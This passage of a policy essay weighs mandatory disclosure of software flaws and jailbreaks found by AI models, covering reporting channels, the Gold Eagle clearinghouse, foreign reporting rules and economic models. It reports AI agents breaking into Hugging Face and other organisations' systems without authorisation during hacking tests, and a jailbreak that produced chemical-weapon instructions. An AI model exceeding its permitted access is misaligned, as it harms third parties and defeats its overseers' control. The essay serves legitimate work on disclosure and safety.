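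Other companies offer less. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this is partly because companies fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Both have worked on finding jailbreaks, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so they would benefit from better treatment of testers. But their account of the reporting channels is specific enough for others to check.

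They propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

1. Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Testers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Each developer should publish the standard by which it grades jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
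3. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
4. Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and defences with each other.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them against a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and publish statistics. It would also use money from the developers to pay the people who report. That funding could make it reluctant to criticise the developers, so a law that relied on the clearinghouse should provide another source of income.

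*FLARE-AI* implements one part of this plan with an open-source form that lets a person send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. The person first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, compared with 15 of the 53 fields on one existing form.

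The form's question about abuse material protects the person reporting. Possessing such an image can be a crime even for someone who only wants to show that a model produced it, so the form directs that person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. A law that required evidence with every safeguard report would need the same exception.

By default, *FLARE-AI* does not store reports on its own servers, which avoids creating one large collection of jailbreaks for attackers to steal. Its designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. *FLARE-AI* does not format reports for regulators. A government could still adopt its basic fields, so that people and companies would not have to describe the same jailbreak differently to each recipient.

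### Why "fix, then publish" fits poorly

In ordinary disclosure, publication follows a patch. The maintainer of the image library can correct the faulty line of code and test that the malicious file no longer works. A model's safeguards are harder to repair because the model responds to a huge range of wordings, so blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that repairs must take a long time, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. But even a good repair may only lower a jailbreak's success rate.

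If a repair cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 5%, an attacker who tries 20 times still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The repair is useful, especially if the developer bans accounts after a few failures, but calling the problem fixed would be misleading. A report should give the success rate before and after the repair and the number of attempts testers made.

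When a jailbreak works on several models, one developer may reduce the danger in a week while another takes three months. Publishing the method after the first repair would expose the second developer's model. Waiting for every developer could delay publication forever, because some models have weights that anyone can download, and their developers cannot update the copies people already have.

If publication depended on a complete fix, a developer could keep a serious weakness secret indefinitely by truthfully saying the fix was unfinished. A disclosure minimum should instead set separate rules for warning others about a jailbreak and for revealing how it works. Within 72 hours of confirming a serious jailbreak, the developer would have to tell the authority and other developers whose models might be affected. By a fixed date, perhaps 90 days later, it would have to publish the kind of harm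 involved, the models affected and how well its repair worked. The exact method could stay confidential for as long as it remained dangerous.

This duty should apply only to serious jailbreaks, such as those that reliably get a model to help with many kinds of cyberattack. Developers have begun to agree on what "serious" means. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A government could use that scale at first, but an independent body should make the final decision on grades, because a low grade would exempt a developer from reporting.

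## Who should receive the reports?

A single database of serious, unfixed flaws would help defenders decide what to repair first, but anyone who stole it would have a list of ways into thousands of systems.

The database would add to the existing risk, because the companies that found the flaws would keep their own records. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each hold 1,000 unfixed flaws and each has a 5% chance of having them all stolen in any year. On average, thieves would get 500 flaws a year. A database of all 10,000 flaws, with the same 5% risk, would add another 500 a year on average, and a single theft would expose every flaw. The database is worth having only if it gets enough flaws fixed sooner to outweigh the extra risk. Some recipients might also want to use the flaws for their own attacks.

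### How Gold Eagle works

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from searching the same code twice, find and verify flaws, and coordinate patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not require them to report flaws.

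The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) also noted that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and that Anthropic was expected to take part. WaterISAC, through which US water utilities share security information, told members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it was participating and that they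 could apply to join directly.

VINCE, a web platform on which CERT/CC has brought finders and software makers together since 2020, is part of the reporting route. Accounts differ on whether it takes in reports directly. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, whereas Cybersecurity Dive reported that VINCE itself would take in the reports. The first account fits better with what National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters at the launch, when he described one platform for intake and VINCE as the hub for coordination. CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE, according to guidance quoted in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

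If a developer reported the image flaw, Gold Eagle would check whether it was real and whether somebody else had already reported it. If the clearinghouse selected the flaw, CERT/CC could contact the volunteers and the phone maker through VINCE. But according to K&L Gates, two weeks after the launch the administration had not explained how it would set priorities, so a developer that wanted the volunteers to know would be wise to write to them as well.

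CERT/CC belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University operates and the Pentagon sponsors. K&L Gates explains that such centres must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, so that companies can trust them with sensitive data. They must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. The Pentagon runs offensive cyber operations, so companies have reason to ask whether that disclosure could include an unfixed flaw.

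### Can it handle the reports?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and helped write both international standards on handling flaws, sees some value in the idea, because a clearinghouse that discarded false and duplicate reports before maintainers saw them would save volunteers a lot of work. But in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. People still have to get each report to the right team and fix the flaw, and she compares a disclosure programme without internal procedures to "an organism without a digestive system". One of her examples is CISA itself, whose keys to an Amazon cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months because, she says, it lacked procedures for routing and escalating a warning.

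Moussouris also told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts. Suppose five large AI companies together send CERT/CC 80 reports a day and it can handle 60. After 90 days, 1,800 reports would be waiting. Each would still be secret and worth stealing, and would have helped a maintainer only if the finder had also sent it to the maintainer directly.

Coordinating searches has limits too, because researchers outside the programme will examine whatever software they like. A central body also cannot decide for everyone which vulnerabilities to fix first. Moussouris points out that at least two of the four tests in CISA's Directive 26-04 depend on the organisation applying them. For example, a hospital and a bank might run the same library, with only one of them exposing it to the internet.

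Other experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector already does much of this work. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat all started within a few months of Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, a security executive, would rather rebuild CISA than create a new body. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks worries about false reports are somewhat outdated because organisations have become better at telling real flaws from nonsense. He sees an important role for government in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Lorenc runs one of the competing projects and Moussouris sells advice on disclosure, but a private company would find this role hard to match, because government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and can reach organisations that aren't any company's customers.

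The Treasury is an odd choice to lead. The choice is partly explained by large banks being among the first companies to use Claude Mythos, but Moussouris notes that maintainers and researchers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but none with the Treasury. The department has also been hacked. In *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that the bureau, FinCEN, had not disclosed what the attackers might have seen. FinCEN collects the reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions, so it already runs the kind of compulsory central store that a disclosure floor might create. The hack shows that attackers target such bureaus, though it is not direct evidence about Gold Eagle's security.

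By early December, the government did not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many were real or how many had led to a patch. Moussouris had urged it to record repair rates and times to patch from the start, since otherwise "nobody will know if it helped". The Record also quoted an official as saying that the team was still building a way to send details of flaws to the people who needed them without leaks. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the launch announcement left open how long findings would stay inside the programme and whether participating software makers could warn their own customers. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had faced the same uncertainty.

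### Legal protection that runs out on 11 December

The official at the launch also told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share, exempts that information from public-records requests, and lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

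Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025 and has since revived it for short periods, with further brief gaps. A temporary funding bill moved its next expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked any long renewal that lacks his amendment against government pressure on social media companies. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) suggested that the decision might fall to the next Congress.

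A lapse might cause harm gradually. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing during the year of short extensions, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. Such reluctance would hurt a new programme like Gold Eagle more than an established one.

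The Act may not protect every report, even while it is in force. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, former federal security official Shane Barney said that unclear protection could make companies hesitate, particularly over flaws that have no fix. A disclosure law could remove this doubt by naming VINCE and any similar platform as protected recipients.

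### China's two-day rule

China already requires companies to report product flaws to the state. Under rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report covers the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and the harm it could do. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier immediately. Anyone outside the company who finds a flaw may tell the company, but may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the company.

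A case from November 2021 shows how state reporting can conflict with ordinary disclosure. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free tool that a huge number of programs use to record their activity, and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. Most security researchers would consider that the correct step. According to Chinese press reports, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

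The evidence that Chinese intelligence benefits from the rules is strong but indirect. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with bodies that have ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* observed that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and judged that the increase "likely" reflected the first full year of the rules. Earlier, in 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that a national flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security was usually quick to publish, but slower with serious flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting.

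None of this work publicly traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Chinese hacking groups were already improving and might have found more zero-days even without the rules. Still, a foreign company deciding whether to trust the system has to consider who can read its report, and has little reason to wait for proof of misuse.

### How the US decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government also keeps some flaws secret so that it can use them. It decides which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it and whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board of representatives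 from about ten departments and agencies decides. The board includes the NSA and CIA as well as the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage an attack could do. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. Agreements with partners can keep some flaws out of the process, for example when a seller has supplied one under a contract that forbids disclosure.

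EternalBlue, an NSA method of attacking Windows, shows what can go wrong. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, apparently after the NSA warned it, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. Many organisations had not installed Microsoft's patch.

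The public knows little about how often the government discloses flaws rather than keeping them secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, including ten that it had held back in earlier years. The office did not reveal how many flaws the government kept, so the share disclosed could be about nine in ten (if it kept four) or fewer than three in ten (if it kept 100).

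The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the maintainer is aware of it, and the process does not cover publicly known flaws. If a disclosure floor required companies to tell the maintainer before the government, or at the same time, agencies could no longer decide to withhold the flaw from the maintainer. But they could also use the flaw to attack systems without the board's review until a patch arrived. Telling the maintainer first therefore helps, but it cannot replace a ban on using the reports for attacks.

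### The objection to state reporting in Europe

Security experts raised similar fears while the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act. In October 2023 more than 50 of them signed an open letter against requiring manufacturers to tell governments about exploited flaws within a day. They argued that dozens of agencies would gain access to a running list of software with unfixed flaws, that some governments might use the list for spying, and that someone might steal it. They also expected researchers to report fewer flaws to manufacturers if each report could lead to a government being notified.

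The experts wanted lawmakers to drop the requirement or change it substantially, so that agencies would have to promise not to use the reports for intelligence or attacks, and manufacturers would report only after a fix was available. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but required little technical detail in the first two reports and let national teams delay forwarding them. In exceptional cases, such as when wider sharing would create an immediate and serious risk, a manufacturer can also ask that ENISA get only a bare notice at first.

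These safeguards protect against leaks better than against spying. The Act does not expressly forbid governments from using reports for their own attacks, although the experts had asked for such a ban. But the duty covers only flaws that attackers have already used. The image flaw is different because the developer whose model found it may be the only one who knows about it. A law that sent such flaws to dozens of governments would be much more dangerous than the one the experts opposed.

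### Five possible recipients

| Recipient | What it does well | Main weakness | What it should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | Repairs the flaw | May not answer, and cannot warn everyone who uses the software | Full details of every confirmed flaw |
| A neutral coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Finds all the affected makers and merges duplicate reports | Has few staff and cannot make anyone act | Full details when several makers are involved or the maintainer is silent |
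| A civilian security agency, such as CISA | Warns hospitals and utilities, and directs federal agencies to patch | Depends on politics for its budget and influence | The product, the severity and ways to limit the danger, for the most serious flaws |
| An intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Knows foreign attackers and has expertise in cryptography | May want to use the flaw | Nothing by default |
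| An AI regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Compares companies and sees what models can do | Usually cannot repair software or warn its users | Totals and ages of unreported flaws, and evidence of new abilities |

Sending a report only to the maintainer creates the fewest copies of it. This works well for a flaw in one product with a responsive owner, which probably describes most cases. The image library is a harder case because its volunteer maintainers may not know that a hospital or a phone maker uses it. A coordinator can ask likely makers whether they use the library.

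A civilian agency is the most suitable government recipient. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a statute that already lets the agency receive information about flaws related to critical infrastructure. But a law that names CISA as the recipient also has to fund it. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been sending fewer alerts because of lower staffing and funding. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the new task force had left CISA out, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

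An intelligence agency has valuable knowledge, and a government would find it hard to handle weaknesses in cryptography without one. For ordinary flaws, CISA could keep unpublished reports to itself and still ask the NSA whether foreign hackers are attacking a certain product. The government could then draw on the NSA's knowledge without giving the agency a supply of new flaws that companies had to reveal by law.

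AI regulators need a different kind of information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearinghouse to collect evidence of "dual-use" abilities, which could help both defenders and attackers. If a model became able to break into hospital systems by itself, the developer, an outside researcher or a government tester could report it, and agencies and companies could prepare before other developers built models with the same ability. The report would not need to describe any unfixed flaws.

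Executive Order 14409 is the nearest US government equivalent in 2026, but it handles software flaws and model abilities separately. Software flaws go to Gold Eagle. Abilities are assessed through a secret testing process, in which the director of the NSA decides whether a model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Both arrangements are voluntary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues allowed for compulsory reports. One advantage of the separation is that officials who judge a model's hacking ability don't need to see the specific flaws it has found. But defenders need to be told when a new ability is likely to produce a surge of reports, and the order does not clearly make anyone responsible for telling them.

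### Making a central store less dangerous

The best protection against theft is to collect less. A government database could hold only the product's name, the severity, the date and a hash of the full report, while the report itself stayed with the finder and the maintainer. A thief would then learn that a particular image library had a critical flaw, but not where the flaw was. This protects less than it used to, because an attacker with a good AI model could search a small library in an afternoon. The government could therefore replace the names of small projects with code numbers and store the key elsewhere.

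Collecting less information also makes duplicates harder to spot. If two companies describe the same fault in different words, the hashes of their reports will not match. To merge the reports, the coordinator needs at least the name of the faulty file and function, which is most of what an attacker would want. It therefore makes sense for only one coordinator to hold these details, as briefly as possible, and for every other body to work from summaries.

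Deleting the technical details of each flaw once it is fixed limits how much a thief can take at once. If 80 reports arrive each day and the average fix takes 60 days, a store that does this will hold the details of about 4,800 flaws, while one that deletes nothing will hold 29,200 after a year. Many of the older flaws will still work against organisations that have not installed the patch, and the store may hold details that nobody has published. The store can keep the dates and severities, which are enough to study how quickly makers repair flaws.

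A ban on offensive use is harder to enforce, because an agency can claim that it found the flaw itself. Access logs would help. They would record who opened each report, when, and the reason they gave, and an inspector outside the agency would check them. If an attack team started using a flaw nine days after a colleague opened the report on it, the inspector could demand evidence that the team had found the flaw independently. The ban should also cover contractors and foreign partners, or an agency could get around it by passing reports to them.

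Moussouris advises anyone who builds such a store to plan for a breach. The operator would have to tell every affected finder and maintainer within hours, and they would have to assume that attackers knew the flaws. If the store held 4,800 flaws, maintainers could not fix them all in the seven days that Anthropic and others allow for a flaw under attack. They might manage 50, which is a good reason to limit full reports to cases where the coordinator has work to do.

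### Sharing across borders

A single software flaw can involve people in several countries. The developer whose model found the image flaw might be in California, the volunteers in Brazil and Norway, and the phone maker in South Korea. If each country required its own full report, the flaw would soon be in four or more government databases, although only the volunteers could fix the library.

China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days of learning about them. Suppose a US law required the developer to notify every affected maker within a week, and one of them was a Chinese phone company. The company would have to report the flaw to the ministry perhaps weeks before the volunteers had a fix. The Chinese state would then learn of an unfixed flaw because of a US law meant to protect users. Leaving Chinese makers out until the fix is ready would avoid this, but their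 customers, many of them outside China, would be exposed for longer. A disclosure floor should require early notice only to the maintainer and let the coordinator decide when to tell everyone else.

Governments can cooperate without pooling reports of unfixed flaws. In July 2026, US, British, Dutch and Japanese bodies published joint guidance that gives software makers in several countries the same advice on receiving reports. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* places its publication a day after Gold Eagle's launch. The EU goes further with its single reporting platform for manufacturers.

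The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a broader but weaker commitment. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious AI incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An incident alert would have been useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the promise would probably not cover a flaw like the one in the image library, which has not caused an incident.

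The signatories could make the promise more useful by agreeing on a short common warning that names the affected product, how urgent the danger is and what users should do. They could also accept a company's report to one of them as a report to all. Countries that do not trust each other with details of unfixed flaws could still exchange these warnings once a patch is out, when users who have not installed it most need to be warned quickly.

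## How would a duty to disclose change what developers do?

If the law covers only flaws that a company knows about, each flaw it finds brings a deadline, staff costs and perhaps evidence for a future lawsuit, so the company might search less. Maintainers could then hear about fewer flaws than they do under voluntary disclosure.

A company can avoid learning about vulnerabilities and threats it would have to disclose. It can close a free scanning service, leave possible vulnerabilities unreviewed, or stop reading the records of its own hacking tests. It can also delete conversations sooner, so that nobody notices an attacker among its users. None of these steps requires lying, and most look like ordinary cost-cutting.

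After data breaches, some lawyers already tell investigators not to recommend improvements, or limit who inside the company may read the findings, because a written report could end up in court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) documents this through interviews with more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. The interviews show that legal risk affects what companies are willing to write down, though they cannot measure how much security suffers.

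### Why a duty can reduce testing

Economists have studied this problem mainly for companies that can test the quality of the products they sell. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) modeled a seller that can test for free and found that it will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. Under a mandatory rule, buyers infer that a silent seller never tested, because it would have had to publish the result. The seller can then skip the test without buyers suspecting that it is hiding something.

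That result depends on buyers being suspicious of a seller who stays silent. The volunteers who maintain the image library are not the AI developer's customers, and nobody thinks worse of the developer for saying nothing about the library's code. The developer therefore faces much less pressure to disclose voluntarily than the seller in the model does.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished between sellers and buyers who acquire information at a cost. A seller who learns that its land is valuable can charge more for the land even if required to reveal what it learned. A buyer who pays for a survey and finds oil loses the reward if it has to tell the owner before the sale, so a duty to disclose may leave buyers with too little reason to look. An AI developer searching other people's code is closer to the buyer, because it pays for the search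 and most of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that must pay to test their products and buyers who cannot tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding something. In an invented example of the argument, a firm can pay 8 to test its product. Good and bad results are equally likely, and publishing one raises or lowers the firm's profit by 20. If the firm must publish either result, testing loses it 8 on average. If it may hide a bad result, and a quarter of silent firms are doing so, buyers' suspicion lowers every silent firm's profit by a quarter of 20, or 5. A firm that tests then gains 20 half the time and loses 5 otherwise, an average gain of 7.5 before the cost of the test. A firm that doesn't test loses 5. Testing is therefore worth 12.5 to the firm, more than the 8 it costs.

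In the full model, a test has some value to the firm even under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can adjust its price to the result, but it is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure. Either system can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if it leads firms to discover and publish enough extra good news to outweigh the bad news they hide and the cost of the additional tests.

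This condition does not fit software flaws well. The useful information is nearly always bad news, and a finder has little reason to hide a flaw in somebody else's product unless reporting it is burdensome or keeping it secret is profitable. The argument applies better to a developer's own failures, such as a jailbreak or an escaped agent, which could drive customers away.

Penalties for concealment can also do harm. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that risks a fine if an inspector catches it concealing information. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the firm's search for information. In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016), auditors cannot tell whether a company concealed a breach or never noticed it, which makes it hard to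 choose a penalty that does more good than harm.

### When does a search stop being worthwhile?

In the following invented example, a company decides whether to search a group of open-source projects. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. The benefits count only what the company receives, such as publicity, experience and safer software of its own.

| Situation | Benefit | Cost of search | Flaws found | Handling cost per flaw | Gain or loss |
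|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 200 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Duty adds 2 per flaw | 200 | 100 | 50 | 3 | −50 |
| Legal protection cuts the added cost to 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Same protection, but the model finds 80 flaws | 200 | 100 | 80 | 1.5 | −20 |
| Duty adds 2 per flaw, but searching costs only 20 | 200 | 20 | 50 | 3 | 30 |

Without a duty, the company gains 50 from the search. A duty that adds 2 per flaw costs it another 100 in total, turning the gain into a loss of 50, so the company cancels the search. If legal protection cuts the added cost to 0.5 per flaw, the company gains 25 and goes ahead. It breaks even when the duty adds 1 per flaw.

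The last two rows show that better AI could make a company either more or less likely to search for flaws. Finding more flaws adds work to each search, but cheaper searches leave more money for reporting. In either case, a company would probably keep searching its own products, since the benefits are large. It would be more likely to stop searching other people's code if it does so mainly for goodwill. Hacking tests would also continue, because developers need to know how dangerous their models are.

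A duty to disclose would help maintainers only if it brought in more reports of flaws than were lost because developers searched less. A rough estimate from Anthropic's dashboard is that, in November 2026, about 15% to 45% of the flaws Anthropic had confirmed or reported had not reached maintainers. The range depends on how many of its direct reports concerned flaws that outside firms had also confirmed. A duty to report all of these flaws would increase the number reported unless Anthropic cut its searching by more than the unreported share. The true break-even point is lower, since some of the unreported flaws don't need a report.

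More reports would not necessarily lead to more repairs, because some projects already receive more reports than they can handle. Searching slightly less for flaws might barely slow repairs at those projects, but it would leave more flaws for attackers to find first.

### How a duty could encourage developers to look

If all developers had to disclose their near misses, a company that is open about its own would attract less extra scrutiny than it does now. Honest developers may then feel safer running the tests that uncover near misses.

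A fixed deadline also gives a company a reason to prepare. If it must report serious flaws within seven days of confirming them, it can find the maintainer's address, book a reviewer and write the report template before it starts searching. Some of the added work would then be done once instead of for every flaw. A company with no deadline can put off this preparation until its backlog is large.

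One developer's disclosure can also lead others to check their own systems. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that after OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own hacking tests. It found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed. A misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access.

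No law required Anthropic to carry out that review, so the case also shows that a voluntary system can work. But the case began with an incident that Hugging Face had already made public. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company that failed to notice, OpenAI might have been the only one able to warn other developers.

### What happened under other disclosure duties?

The best evidence that a duty to disclose can reduce harm comes from laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that these laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. They used identity theft complaints made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, they could compare changes in states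 with and without one.

The effect is modest, and complaint counts leave out people who never report a theft or never learn of one. The comparison with software flaws is still useful because both kinds of notice reach someone who can act, such as a customer who can freeze their credit or a maintainer who can write a patch. But a company often learns of a breach from the police, a bank or the thieves, so choosing not to look for breaches gives it little protection. If a company's model finds a flaw in a library and the company misses the finding, there may be no outsider to point it out. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a disclosure minimum would discourage companies from searching for flaws.

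Experience in aviation suggests that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme the next year. It soon moved the programme to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can.

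NASA has received more than two million reports, and it removes names before sharing them. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was accidental and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years.

Denmark combined similar protection with a legal duty to report. From 2001, air traffic controllers had to report certain incidents. They could be fined for not reporting, but were protected from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group, records 980 reports from controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

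Protection probably explains much of such a large jump, though this simple before-and-after count doesn't prove that flying became safer. The lesson applies fairly well to incidents and jailbreaks, where the company has made a mistake it might prefer to hide, but less well to flaws in other people's software. The finder of such a flaw has usually done nothing wrong, so the main burden of reporting is staff time, which a promise not to punish doesn't reduce. There are also far fewer frontier developers than pilots, so removing a developer's name may not conceal who it is.

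### Will companies report too much?

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. A bank that misses money laundering can face a large fine, while the law protects it from lawsuits over what it reports, so its safest choice is to report anything doubtful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) models how, as fines rise, banks report transactions that are less and less suspicious, and investigators find it harder to tell which reports matter.

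Suppose an agency can investigate 100 reports a year and cannot tell in advance which ones concern real crimes. If it receives 200 reports and 50 concern real crimes, it will find 25 of those crimes on average. If frightened banks send 1,000 reports and 60 concern real crimes, it will find only six on average, even though it received ten more reports of real crimes.

Takáts compared the model with US records rather than running a controlled test. Reports from banks rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to about 523,000 in 2005, while penalties became tougher and money laundering prosecutions fell. Other changes after the September 2001 attacks could explain part of this. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, law enforcement had followed up with the banks on a median of 4% of reports. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because banks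 dislike the paperwork and investigators can use a report without telling the bank.

The comparison with banks is strongest for misuse of AI. A developer looking at a network scan must judge whether the user is an attacker or a paid tester, much as a bank must judge an odd transfer. Software flaws are easier to judge because a test can show whether they exist. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging a fee for each report. A fee would discourage careless reports about users, but for software flaws it would further discourage companies from searching. Requiring evidence with each flaw report is a better filter.

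The SEC's rule on material cyber incidents produced another kind of excess. Form 8-K has a separate item for announcing these incidents, and some companies used it before they had decided whether an incident was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that handles company filings, asked companies to put voluntary notices under a different item so that investors would not mistake them for reports of material incidents. The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 disclosures by 48 companies in roughly the rule's first eleven months and found that fewer than one in ten described the material effects.

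The SEC's experience is more relevant to public notices than to private ones, because public companies fear accusations of misleading investors, and a report about a software flaw would normally go to a maintainer in private. But the SEC's rule also requires a company to decide "without unreasonable delay" whether an incident is material, so it cannot postpone the reporting deadline by refusing to decide. A similar requirement for confirming flaws would be useful in any disclosure minimum.

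AI developers have an additional reason to report too much, because a long list of serious flaws advertises what their models can do. If a regulator published each company's total, a developer might split one fault into five reports or give minor bugs high ratings. The regulator could reduce the temptation by publishing how many reports maintainers accepted and how many flaws they fixed, and keeping the raw total for its own use. A developer could still raise those numbers by favouring reports to large companies that reply quickly over reports to volunteers who don't.

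### Requiring a minimum amount of looking

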